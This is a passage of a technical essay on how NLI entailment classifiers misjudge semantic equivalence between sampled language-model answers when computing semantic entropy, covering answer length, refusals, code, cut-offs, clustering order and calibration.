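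An audit of merged pairs cannot find false splits, because those pairs are never in the sample. Imagine two judges that each see 1,000 pairs, of which 600 are equivalent:

- The first merges 600 pairs, 552 of them correctly. It misses 48 equivalent pairs, and 90.4% of its verdicts are right overall.
- The second merges only 200 pairs, 184 of them correctly. It misses 416 equivalent pairs, and 56.8% of its verdicts are right overall.

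In both cases 8% of the merges are wrong, so an audit like Chejarla's would give the two judges the same score.

Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error, but it depends heavily on how many of the pairs are equivalent. If a model gives one answer nine times and a different answer once, 36 of the 45 pairs are equivalent, and a program that always answered "same" would be right 80% of the time. On the questions for which McCabe and colleagues' annotator found a single meaning, that program would have agreed with the annotator on every pair, which neither DeBERTa nor GPT-4o-mini did. This is a good reason to report such questions separately.

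The problem reverses when a question has many possible answers. If 100 answers are spread evenly over 20 meanings, only 200 of the 4,950 pairs are equivalent, and a program that always answered "different" would be right 96% of the time.

The 22 errors that Kuhn and colleagues found on TriviaQA show how much this can matter. Suppose the 300 labelled items were pairs and 270 of them were equivalent. The 270 is invented, but it is plausible for a model that often repeats itself. The table compares a program that always answers "same" with two judges that each make 22 errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of equivalent pairs that the judge merges and the share of different pairs that it keeps apart.

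| Judge | False merges (of 30 different pairs) | False splits (of 270 equivalent pairs) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "same" | 30 | 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| All 22 errors are false merges | 22 | 0 | 92.7% | 63.3% |
| All 22 errors are false splits | 0 | 22 | 92.7% | 95.9% |

The judges in the second and third rows are both 92.7% accurate, but the first of these detects only 8 of the 30 real differences and the other detects all of them. If half of the pairs had been equivalent, a judge with the same accuracy would have detected at least 128 of 150 differences, or 85%, even if all its errors were false merges. To distinguish such judges, a study has to report the rates of false merges and false splits separately, along with the numbers of equivalent and different pairs.

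## Which answers do entailment models misjudge?

The best-documented mistake of entailment models is to judge that a short answer and a long one that agrees with it differ in meaning. Small changes of wording, refusals and answers with many claims also lead to these false splits. Researchers have measured false merges, where the model treats different answers as equivalent, much less, although there are reasons to expect them in program code, in very long texts and in sentences that differ by one name or number.

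### Short answers and long answers

Joseph Hoche, Quentin Guimard and Gianni Franchi tested the effect of answer length in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of a set of NQ-Open questions 20 times, and a second language model marked every answer correct or incorrect. For 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest correct answer with the longest correct one. One pair matches "Charles Darwin" with a full sentence that names Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* and gives the year of publication. Another test used 1,000 pairs, each made up of a correct full-sentence answer and the dataset's reference answer, which is usually just a name.

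The judge was Microsoft's deberta-v2-xlarge-mnli, a larger relative of the usual classifier. The researchers averaged the entailment scores from the two directions:

| Pair | Example | Mean score | Pairs that must fail a two-way cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that also gives the year | 0.291 | at least 42% |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" | 0.265 | at least 47% |

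The last column follows from the means. If both scores of a pair are at least 0.5, their average is too. In the first test, if more than 58.2% of the pairs had an average of at least 0.5, the overall mean would exceed 0.582 × 0.5 = 0.291. So at least 41.8% of the pairs would be false splits, and the true share could be much higher.

The extra detail in the longer answer, which Hoche and colleagues blame, can't fully explain the average score of 0.291. The shorter answer doesn't entail that detail, but the longer answer should still entail the shorter one, and a score near 1 in that direction would bring the average to about 0.5 even if the other direction scored zero. With an average of 0.291, the scores from longer to shorter can't have averaged more than 0.582. The classifier therefore often gave too low a score to the entailment from a sentence about Darwin's authorship to the answer "Charles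 Darwin".

A likely reason is that MNLI consists mostly of ordinary sentences, so a bare name is unfamiliar input. The way the researchers attached the question may also have mattered. They write that they joined it to each answer, but their formula includes it only in the premise. If the software follows the formula, the hypothesis in many of these comparisons was a name without the question it answered.

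Every pair in both tests is supposed to match, so the tests can only detect false splits, and a program that always answered "same" would get a perfect score. The matches also depend on the second language model's marking and on the assumption that any two correct answers to a question mean the same. The researchers were proposing their own encoder as a replacement, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

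The length problem probably affects error detection. In their main experiments, Hoche and colleagues let the language models answer at any length. Averaged over three models, semantic entropy with the DeBERTa judge had an AUROC of 0.577 on TriviaQA and 0.488 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, where it did slightly worse than guessing. Kuhn and colleagues had measured 0.83 on TriviaQA with short answers. The two studies also used different language models and sampling settings, so length may not account for all the difference.

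Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, also describe clustering by entailment alone as fragile when answers vary in length. They first grouped identical answers, then answers with very similar vectors, and used the entailment classifier only for the rest. They then adjusted doubtful clusters. Together, these changes raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.614 to 0.730 for Llama3-8B on questions about a supplied passage.

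### Why human checks gave much better results

The same kind of classifier agreed with people on more than 90% of verdicts in the audits by Kuhn and colleagues. The results differ mainly because the studies selected their answer pairs in different ways.

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times, 19 times with "Paris" and once with a long sentence about Paris. The judge wrongly treats the long answer as different in meaning from the short ones but makes no other mistakes. It gets 171 of the 190 pairs right, so its accuracy on randomly chosen pairs is 90%. But it is wrong on the pair of the shortest and longest answers, which is the only pair Hoche and colleagues would have tested.

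Their numbers are also average scores, whereas the human checks counted correct verdicts. The answers in those checks were already mostly short, which leaves less room for this kind of mistake.

Asking for short answers therefore removes much of the problem. When Farquhar and colleagues checked claims from GPT-4's biographies, they told the model to answer in as few words as possible, such as only a name or place, because it otherwise gave long and heavily hedged answers. They attribute DeBERTa's good results on this task partly to the texts being short. Evaluators studying real chatbot use often can't impose such a limit, because users see the long answers.

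### Same meaning, or the same answer to the question?

Some of the splits that frustrate evaluators are correct under the definition of mutual entailment. Pishehvar and colleagues asked a small language model for the capital of Australia, and several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details, including a wrong region, false history and made-up statistics. The longer answers made claims that the shorter ones didn't, so mutual entailment correctly failed. The entropy reached its maximum, as if the model didn't know the capital, even though almost all the samples agreed on it.

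In the BSkyB example from Farquhar and colleagues, the judge likewise correctly separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", by its definition. The entropy of the exact wordings is usually the weaker measure, but here it gave the better result by not flagging the answer.

Logical equivalence is easy to confuse with giving the same answer to a question. Two answers are logically equivalent if neither contains information that the other lacks. They give the same answer if they agree on whatever the question asks for. Logically equivalent answers always give the same answer, but two answers can agree on the capital of Australia and disagree about its history. Even a perfect entailment model would separate the Canberra samples, so a more accurate classifier would not fix this kind of failure.

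Whether two answers agree also depends on the question. "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer if someone asks what year the service began, but only the second answers a question about the exact day. A fixed rule about extra detail will therefore be wrong for some questions, whether it treats such answers as the same or as different.

Pishehvar and colleagues responded by extracting a brief final answer from each sample, either the final number or the last sentence, and comparing those. This suits mathematics problems, where the result usually comes at the end. It is less safe for the Canberra samples, because the last sentence could easily be one of the invented details. Extraction also discards evidence that a model is unreliable on matters the user didn't ask about, such as an invented history of Canberra that differs from sample to sample.

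Sometimes the answers differ in meaning and are all acceptable. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, give the example "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit or a day in the calendar. In another example, a story mentions a red book and a green book, and the question is "What colour was it?" An entailment model is right to separate "red" from "green", but an evaluator would be wrong to treat the resulting high entropy as a sign that the language model is probably wrong.

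### How to include the question

How the evaluator supplies the question can cause false splits. Pishehvar and colleagues at first wrapped each answer in a "Question: ... Answer: ..." template before passing it to deberta-large-mnli. They found that this lowered the entailment scores throughout, even for answers with nearly identical text, and so inflated the entropy. They attribute this to the template being unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Their software now leaves the template out unless the user asks for it.

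This finding comes from the paper's log of problems during development. The paper doesn't report scores with and without the template, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the finding affects a choice that every user of the method has to make.

Leaving out the question doesn't always work, because a fragment such as "Paris" is a statement only when read with the question. The question matters less when all the answers have the same form. Two answers of "Paris" can be compared without it, and so can two complete sentences. This may be why the DeBERTa judge that wasn't given the question did so well in the comparison by McCabe and colleagues.

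In practice, evaluators have these options:

- **The answers alone.** This works for answers that are all complete sentences or all short phrases, but it is risky for a mixture.
- **The question followed directly by the answer.** Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues did this, without labels such as "Question:". But a question followed by a name is still an unusual text for an NLI classifier.
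- **A statement made from both.** Ilia and Aziz had a prompted language model turn each question and answer into a declarative sentence. The result resembles the classifier's training data more closely, but the rewriting step can change the meaning.

A long question may also cause a classifier to overlook the difference between two short answers. If the same forty words precede two three-word answers, most of the words in the two texts match, and a classifier might give too much weight to those matches. I know of no reason to assume that this effect and the effect of the template cancel out, so it is best to test a few known matches and a few known mismatches in the exact format that the evaluation will use.

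### Small changes of wording

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, list three pairs that DeBERTa-large judged not to be equivalent:

| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main function of mitochondria? | They produce energy for the cells. | They provide energy to cells in the body. |
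| What happens when you heat ice? | It eventually boils after becoming water. | It melts into water before boiling. |
| What do mammals have in common? | They are warm-blooded and have hair or fur. | All of them, like humans and dogs, are warm-blooded creatures with hair. |

The answers in the table are slightly shortened. Most people would probably accept each pair as the same answer. The classifier seems plainly wrong on the ice example, since the two sentences describe the same events in the same order. A strict reader could defend it on the other two, because "cells in the body" is narrower than "cells" and "hair or fur" is looser than "hair". The examples show that such splits happen, but Grewal and colleagues chose them to motivate a different method and give no error rate.

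Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, measured something close to this. They wanted to know whether a classifier that labels a pair correctly still does so after a harmless rewording:

1. They took pairs from NLI datasets that the classifier had labelled correctly.
2. They had a language model reword each hypothesis until there were five versions that the classifier itself judged equivalent to the original, by two-way entailment.
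3. They put each new version in place of the original hypothesis and checked whether the label changed.

A premise about beads of perspiration on a man's brow entails "Sweat built up upon his face", so it should also entail the paraphrase "The sweat had built up on his face". ANLI is a set of pairs that people wrote in three rounds to defeat NLI classifiers.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the original pairs | Correct pairs where at least one of five rewordings changed the label |
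|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 91.3% | 11.5% |
| SNLI | 88.9% | 13.4% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 32.7% | 44.0% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 35.9% | 44.7% |

The 11.5% figure for MNLI counts a pair if any of five attempts at rewording changed the label, so the rate for a single rewording is between 2.3% and 11.5%. The ANLI figures are weaker evidence about the effect of wording. Guessing among three labels gives 33% accuracy, so many of the "correct" labels in the last two rows were probably lucky guesses, which change easily. The larger DeBERTa-xlarge model had almost the same rate on MNLI, 11.5%.

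These inconsistencies directly affect clustering. The classifier labelled two sentences as having the same meaning but gave them different relations to a third. When a program compares each new answer only with the first member of a cluster, which paraphrase came first may therefore determine whether a new answer joins that cluster or starts a new one.

The study also found few false merges. Two annotators checked 100 of the rewordings that had passed the two-way test and considered 99% equivalent to the original. But the language model's rewordings were meant to preserve the meaning, so there were few real differences for the classifier to miss.

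### Shared words, names, numbers and negation

A classifier can do well on an NLI dataset by learning patterns that have little to do with meaning. Arakelyan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which NLI models relied heavily on words shared by the premise and hypothesis, or gave too much weight to particular words. An equivalence judge that relied on shared words would falsely merge answers such as "The senator thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the senator", which contain the same words but describe different events.

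The best-known test for this shortcut is HANS, a 2019 collection of such pairs. Its original results are for models older than DeBERTa, so they show which errors to look for but not how often the classifiers that evaluators use now make them. A classifier with high accuracy on MNLI may still rely on the shortcut, because a shortcut that works on the training pairs usually works on test pairs from the same source.

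Factual answers often differ by only a name, a number or a "not", so falsely merging such answers would do the most damage. Hoche and colleagues built 1,000 pairs that could test for this, in which a language model had replaced the correct fact in an answer with a wrong one and kept the rest of the sentence. In one pair, Alfred Wallace replaces Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. They used the pairs to examine a sentence encoder and report no score for the entailment model, which may well do better because it can compare "Darwin" with "Wallace" directly.

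Entailment models can also misjudge numbers, because the same quantity can be written in many forms, such as "1,000" and "one thousand". Converting numbers to a standard form first, as Lamb and colleagues did, avoids this. An evaluator can measure the remaining errors with little effort by changing one name or number in real answers, or adding a "not", and counting how many of the altered answers the model still treats as equivalent to the originals.

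All the tests in this section are in English, as is MNLI, so they don't measure how well a classifier compares answers in other languages. An evaluator working in another language needs a classifier trained for that language and new human labels.

### Refusals

Refusals are hard to compare because they make no claim about the subject of the question. "I'm not sure who wrote it" and "The passage doesn't name an author" both leave the user without an answer, but neither entails the other because the first is about the speaker and the second is about a text. Wordy refusals of this kind caused most of the clustering errors that Lamb and colleagues found.

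Merging refusals correctly can make semantic entropy more misleading. If a model refuses ten times in ten different ways and the judge puts all the refusals in one cluster, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a model that gave one confident answer ten times.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore handled refusals separately in their tests of GPT-4's biographies. If more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", they set the uncertainty to its maximum. They hadn't needed this rule for the older open models, which rarely refused. A list of phrases misses refusals worded differently, and it would mistake a correct answer such as "the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier" for a refusal. Still, finding the refusals before comparing the answers is better than leaving them to an entailment model.

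### Long answers with many claims

Two paragraphs may each contain twenty claims and agree on fifteen of them. A single difference is enough to make mutual entailment fail, so almost every long answer ends up in a cluster of its own. The difference needn't be a disagreement. In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the prompt "Tell me about Einstein", to which one sample may describe his academic work and another his personal life. Neutral is the most accurate label for such a pair, but the evaluator learns from it only that the model chose different topics.

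The consequences appear in their experiments, which compared several uncertainty measures with the factual accuracy of long answers written by language models. The answers responded to 380 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions on 38 topics. For Llama3-70B, semantic entropy had a correlation of −0.067 with accuracy, where −1 would be ideal and 0 means no relation. Their own method reached a rank correlation of −0.229 on the same answers, so the task is hard even for a method designed for it.

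The usual remedy is to compare single claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the biographies. They generated questions for each claim because resampled sentences often covered a different aspect of the person's life, such as family instead of profession. They name the quality of these questions as the main source of errors in the procedure.

Very long texts also exceed the number of tokens the classifier can take. If the software cuts off the excess, two answers that differ only near the end will look identical, and the judge will merge them. Luo and colleagues avoid this by dividing the longer text into overlapping pieces, scoring each one and keeping the highest entailment score. But every extra piece is another chance for the classifier to give a high score by mistake.

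Long premises cause errors even when they fit within the model's input limit. Ilia and Aziz tested whether DeBERTa-large could recognise acceptable answers to 50 ambiguous questions about short passages. The premise was the whole passage, and the hypothesis was a sentence made from the question and one of the sampled answers. DeBERTa-large accepted only 30% to 36% of the answers that a person had labelled acceptable, depending on which language model had written them.

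Entailment models reject some acceptable answers partly because entailment is strict. A passage that mentions a red book and a green one arguably doesn't entail that "the book" was green, although "green" is an acceptable answer. Ilia and Aziz tested a prompted Mistral model with 12 billion parameters on the same answers. When they asked it whether the passage entailed a sentence stating the answer, it accepted 56% to 63% of the acceptable answers. When they asked whether the answer was plausible given the passage, it accepted 71% to 80%. Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the question, at least in this small test.

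### Program code

Programs that do the same thing can look quite different, and changing one character can change what a program does. Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, used deberta-v2-xlarge-mnli to group solutions to 164 programming problems and noticed inconsistent clusters. They point out that the classifier may separate a for loop from a while loop that implements the same algorithm (a false split). It may also group programs because they share variable names or similar syntax (a false merge).

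They don't report how often either happened, but their other results give some reason to suspect false merges. With ordinary sampling, 1,256 of the 1,640 programs failed, yet the average semantic entropy was only 0.55, roughly the value when eight of ten samples fall into one cluster and two into another. One would expect such low entropy with so many failures if the classifier merged programs that behave differently. The language model may also have repeated the same mistakes, and the published averages can't separate these explanations. Running the programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs could separate them, because it tests directly whether two solutions do the same thing.

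## What is lost when a graded score becomes a yes or no?

An entailment score can take any value from 0 to 1, but clustering needs a yes or no for each pair of answers. With an entailment threshold τ of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes, although the first means roughly even odds of entailment and the second means near certainty. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give opposite results despite differing by only 0.02. Picking the most probable of the three labels has the same drawback, because a tiny change in the probabilities can change the label.

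The score can't be recovered from a yes-or-no verdict. A method that has the scores can still compute the verdicts, so in principle the best method that uses scores is at least as good as the best method that uses only verdicts. Whether the existing graded methods do at least as well in practice has to be tested by experiment.

Grewal and colleagues argue against mutual entailment on the grounds that closeness of meaning comes in degrees, and an all-or-nothing rule gives near-paraphrases no credit for being close. Their three examples don't settle whether the cut-off is at fault, because they include DeBERTa's labels but not its scores. If the two answers about heating ice scored 0.45, the cut-off discarded useful evidence, but if they scored 0.02, the classifier itself was wrong and keeping the score wouldn't have helped.

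### How much one verdict changes the entropy

The cut-off has the largest effect in small samples. With two answers, the frequency-based entropy is 0 if the judge merges them and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it doesn't. If the cut-off is 0.5, a drop in the entailment score from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore moves the entropy from the lowest value two answers can produce to the highest.

Larger samples soften the jump. Suppose all the answers mean the same, so that the entropy should be 0, and the judge wrongly puts one of them in a cluster of its own:

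| Number of answers | Entropy after one false split |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.20 |

But a larger sample also gives the judge more chances to separate answers that mean the same. If each comparison with the first answer has an independent 5% chance of a false split, ten equivalent answers all end up in one cluster 63% of the time (0.95⁹), and twenty do so only 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹).

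The entropy doesn't show whether a split was a mistake. It is 0.33 both for nine answers of "Paris" and one of "Rome", and for nine short answers of "Paris" and one long sentence about Paris that the judge has split off.

### False merges against false splits

Raising τ prevents some false merges and causes some false splits. The two-way rule applies τ to the lower of a pair's two entailment scores, since both scores exceed τ only if the lower one does. Imagine twelve pairs of answers with these lower scores:

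- Six pairs that mean the same: 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.31.
- Six pairs that differ: 0.71, 0.46, 0.22, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02.

| τ | False merges | False splits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3 |

No value of τ removes every error, because one pair that differs in meaning scores 0.71, higher than two of the pairs that match. Separating the two lists completely would require a better classifier.

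Using the lower score makes the test stricter than τ suggests. Suppose the classifier wrongly scores a true entailment below τ 10% of the time, independently in each direction. An equivalent pair then fails 19% of the time, because an error in either direction is enough to split it. If neither answer entails the other, a false merge takes two errors, which at the same error rate happens only 1% of the time. The rule gives less protection when one answer really does entail the other, as with "A man is eating pizza" and "A man eats something", because a single error then produces a false merge. (The same pair always gets the same scores from the classifier, so these percentages describe errors across different pairs, not across repeated runs.)

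Which error does more harm depends on the use. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether code from a language model is wrong. They consider false merges the more serious error because these make wrong code look reliable, while false splits only make the model look less certain than it is. False splits are safer if the code will run without human review, but they create unnecessary work if every uncertain answer goes to a member of staff.

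Their own judge, a prompted Gemini-2.5-Flash, mostly made the safer mistake of separating programs that behave the same. They checked it by running Python programs written by two language models. For both models, 96.1% of the clusters with more than one program contained only programs with identical outputs. But 10% to 18% of programs, depending on the model, were outside the largest cluster of programs that shared their output. These percentages may be somewhat too high, since programs that agree on every test can still differ on other inputs.

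Entailment models made the opposite mistake on the same kind of material. In more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, they put all the solutions into one cluster, and the resulting entropy was hardly better than chance at detecting wrong code. This makes false merges a likelier explanation for the low entropies that Foodeei and colleagues found for programs that mostly failed. It also means that whether a value of τ is strict or lenient depends on the answers being compared. The same cut-off can cause mainly false splits when short factual answers are compared with long ones, and mainly false merges when the answers are code.

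### When A matches B and B matches C

As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* points out, clustering methods assume that sameness of meaning is transitive. A cut-off doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose a model gives three answers to "When did the shop open?":

- A: "in the late 1990s"
- B: "around 1999"
- C: "about the year 2000"

In an invented example with three answers, the entailment scores are 0.62 for A and B, 0.58 for B and C, and 0.41 for A and C, the same in both directions. With the cut-off τ at 0.5, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C.

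The usual procedure compares each new answer only with the first member of each cluster, so the order of the answers now matters:

- **Order A, B, C.** A opens a cluster and B joins it. The program compares C with A, finds no match, and opens a second cluster. The entropy is 0.64.
- **Order B, A, C.** B opens a cluster, and A and C both match it. There is one cluster, and the entropy is 0.

Four of the six possible orders give an entropy of 0.64, and the other two give 0. Orders with the same entropy can still produce different clusters. For example, starting with C groups B with C and leaves A alone.

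Other values of τ give other results from the same three scores:

| τ | Matching pairs | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | all three | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | A–B and B–C | 1 or 2, depending on the order | 0 or 0.64 |
| 0.6 | A–B | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | none | 3 | 1.10 |

The entropy can therefore range from its minimum to its maximum for three answers, even though the model's answers and the classifier's scores stay the same. The result depends on the order only at τ = 0.5, where one answer matches both of the others but those two don't match each other. At the other three values, the matches happen to be transitive.

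Kuhn and colleagues describe their equivalence test as slightly soft and note that the clusters might depend on the order of comparison. They say this causes no noticeable trouble because most of the cases they inspected look clear-cut, but they don't report how many they inspected or how often the order mattered.

Bouchard and colleagues tested the effect of order with their prompted judge. They took 100 Python problems and 100 SQL problems for each of two language models, shuffled the ten sampled solutions to each problem ten times, and clustered them again each time. The AUROC varied little. This is reassuring for studies that report an average over many questions, but less so for a system that acts on the entropy of one question, since changes on individual questions can cancel out in the AUROC.

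### Other ways to form the clusters

Comparing each answer with a cluster's first member is still current practice, and Vashurin and colleagues do this. An evaluator willing to compare more pairs has two main alternatives.

Chain merging, as in *VISTA*, puts answers in the same cluster if a series of matches connects them. At τ = 0.5, it always puts A, B and C in one cluster. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) use chain merging in *HEDGE* to detect false answers to questions about medical images.

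All-pairs matching adds an answer to a cluster only if it matches every member. It never puts A and C together, so at τ = 0.5 it always gives two clusters. However, B matches both A and C, so it could join either. If the answers are processed in order, B's cluster depends on that order. Choosing the better match puts B with A, but requires the graded scores that the cut-off was supposed to replace.

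Grouping B with A rather than with C changes the entropy if the answers have different probabilities. If A has probability 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 when B is grouped with A and 0.67 when B is grouped with C.

The rules also respond differently to errors. The last column of this table assumes ten equivalent answers and a 5% chance of a false split for each pair, independent of the other pairs:

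| Rule | A, B and C at τ = 0.5 | Chance that ten equivalent answers form one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Match the first member | 1 or 2 clusters | 63% |
| Chain merging | 1 cluster | almost 100% |
| All-pairs matching | 2 clusters | 10% |

Chain merging does well here because an answer needs only one correct match to stay with the rest, while all-pairs matching does badly because it needs all 45 verdicts to be right.

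False merges reverse the comparison, harming chain merging more than first-member matching. Suppose five answers say Paris and five say Rome, and each of the 25 pairs across the two groups has a 2% chance of a false merge. Under chain merging, one such error joins the two groups and lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. First-member matching compares only five of the 25 pairs, so the chance of an error is about 10%, and an error usually misplaces one answer and lowers the entropy to 0.67.

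These percentages are rough because real errors are not independent. A long answer that fails to match one short answer will probably fail to match the others too, and chain merging can't group it with them unless some answer of medium length matches both the long answer and a short one.

Gautam and colleagues add a contradiction filter to stop chains from joining opposites. A pair that the classifier labels a contradiction in either direction already fails the two-way test, so the filter can only make a difference if it checks answers that a chain would join indirectly. It would then keep "Paris" and "Rome" apart if the classifier recognised the contradiction, but it wouldn't separate A from C in the example if the classifier labelled them neutral.

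Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, who group vectors instead of using an entailment model, similarly guard against loose clusters. They found that a single quality score for the whole grouping can hide one bad cluster, so they also reject any grouping in which some cluster's members are too far from its most central answer. Because this check uses distances, it also limits how far apart any two members can be: if A and C are each within a distance *r* of the central answer B, they are within 2*r* of each other. High entailment scores for A–B and B–C, however, place no limit on how low the score for A–C can be.

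Another approach is to look for groups in the overall pattern of matches, so that one wrong verdict has little effect when many others are right. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) applies spectral clustering, a method of this type, to a language model's verdicts and relies on it to remove the judge's errors. That is plausible for scattered errors, but less so when the judge consistently separates long answers from short ones, because those errors also form a pattern.

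### Can more samples make up for wrong verdicts?

If wrong verdicts were random and equally common for every meaning, an evaluator who knew the error rates could correct for them by averaging over many pairs. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, examine what happens when the judge recognises some meanings better than others, for example because the model expresses one meaning in short answers and another in long ones. In their model, the chance that the judge treats two answers as the same is

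- q if their meanings differ
- q + Δw_c if both have the meaning c

Here q is the rate of false merges, Δ measures how much better than chance the judge is, and w_c is the judge's sensitivity to the meaning c. Even an evaluator who knows all these numbers can't correct an individual verdict without knowing what the two answers mean.

Averages over many verdicts can also mislead. One of Yu and Liu's examples has three meanings, with sensitivities of 1, 2 and 4. Suppose one language model gives these meanings with probabilities of about 0.51, 0.45 and 0.04, for an entropy of 0.84, and another with probabilities of 0.63, 0.13 and 0.24, for an entropy of 0.90. The expected share of "same" verdicts depends on Σ w_c p_c², which is about 0.67 for both models, so this share can't distinguish them. Averages over linked groups of three or four answers can't either. The averages first differ for linked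 groups of five, where they are much noisier.

A judge with uneven sensitivity can make the entropy harder to estimate than a second judge does, even if it recognises every meaning at least as well. With three meanings and *n* answers, an estimate from an evenly sensitive judge can converge on the true entropy as long as Δ shrinks more slowly than n^(−3/4). With an uneven judge, Δ generally has to shrink more slowly than n^(−5/8), so the judge has to be further from chance.

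In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to judges that are more likely to merge some pairs of meanings than others, as one would expect for close meanings. For the judges they study, the exponent is −2/3 or −5/8, again stricter than for an even judge.

Both papers concern very weak judges and very large samples, so they don't predict the error from ten answers and a DeBERTa model. They also assume independent errors, which real classifiers don't make. But they do show that uneven errors in yes-or-no verdicts don't simply average out, even when the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. A graded score could help by showing which verdicts are doubtful, if it measures doubt reasonably well.

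### Does a score of 0.5 mean a 50% chance?

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the pairs with an entailment score of 0.8 are entailments. If a classifier is calibrated on MNLI, its scores can still be badly wrong on a language model's answers.

One reason is that the share of entailments differs. About a third of MNLI pairs are entailments, which is odds of 1 to 2. If a model nearly always repeats itself, 90% of the pairs may be entailments, which is odds of 9 to 1. Provided that the two kinds of pair otherwise look as they do in MNLI, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds:

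corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds in the new data / odds in MNLI)

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 1 × 9 / 0.5 = 18, or a probability of 95%. If only 10% of the new pairs were entailments, the same score would mean a probability of 18%.

The new pairs usually look different as well. In the tests by Hoche and colleagues, pairs of answers that were supposed to match had average scores of only 0.29 and 0.27. Among such pairs, a score of 0.3 is far from a 30% chance of equivalence, and correcting for the share of entailments would not fix that.

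In two-way entailment, each score covers only one direction. Suppose both scores are 0.7 and perfectly calibrated. The chance that both entailments hold is 0.49 if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how strongly they are correlated. A pair can therefore pass a cut-off of 0.5 in both directions and still be more likely to differ in meaning than to match.

It's unclear what an intermediate score should represent. It could mean that the hypothesis is only fairly probable given the premise, that people would disagree about the label, or that the classifier handles this kind of text poorly. The usual training data doesn't distinguish these cases. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) points out that pairs with the same label can differ greatly in how probable the hypothesis is, and recommends that annotators give a number instead. *Distributed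 NLI* (2021) criticises the assumption that each pair has one true label and proposes training models to predict how a large group's opinions would divide.

Calibration matters because it would give the cut-off a clear meaning. If *p* is the true probability that two answers mean the same, merging them is the better choice when

p > cost of a false merge / (cost of a false merge + cost of a false split)

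If both kinds of error are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, and if a false merge is three times as bad, it is 0.75. These cut-offs are not justified if a raw entailment score replaces *p*. An uncalibrated score can still rank pairs well, but the evaluator needs labelled pairs to find a suitable τ.

### Are most scores near 0 or 1?

A cut-off loses little information if hardly any scores are near it. If 95% of scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, moving τ from 0.1 to 0.9 would change at most 5% of the entailment verdicts in each direction, and cases like the A, B and C example would be rare. A graded method would also gain little, since the scores would already be almost yes-or-no.

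There is some reason to expect an entailment model's probabilities to be close to 0 or 1. Training on single labels pushes the probability of the official label towards 1, even for pairs on which people disagreed. Softmax also turns moderate differences in the raw scores into extreme probabilities. When only two labels are plausible, a difference of 5 gives probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%.

A histogram of DeBERTa's scores on pairs of sampled answers would show how much information a cut-off discards, but published ones are hard to find. The averages from Hoche and colleagues don't help much, because a mean of 0.29 could come from scores all close to 0.29 or from a mix of scores near 0 and 1.

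The nearest evidence concerns older classifiers and the deliberately difficult ANLI pairs. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) gives the average probability of the correct label and the average entropy of the three probabilities. The entropy is in bits here, so its maximum is about 1.58. These are the results for first-round pairs that call for reasoning:

| Classifier | Mean probability of the correct label | Mean entropy (bits) |
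|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa ensemble from round 3 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| DistilBERT-base | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| BERT-base | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.44 | 0.98 |

An entropy of 0.08 bits means that a classifier gives one label about 99% of the probability, so the RoBERTa ensemble was typically near-certain. But it must have scored a wrong label highest for roughly a quarter of the pairs. Keeping its scores would do little to correct these errors, because the scores are extreme even when they are wrong. By contrast, BERT-base and ALBERT-base had average entropies close to that of a two-to-one split between two labels, so many of their scores must have been intermediate.

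How much information a cut-off loses thus depends on the classifier, and probably on the answers as well. Evaluators can measure the loss on their own data by counting how many scores fall between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. They should look separately at questions where the clusters change with τ, because a small share of intermediate scores can still affect many questions.

### What a yes-or-no verdict offers in return

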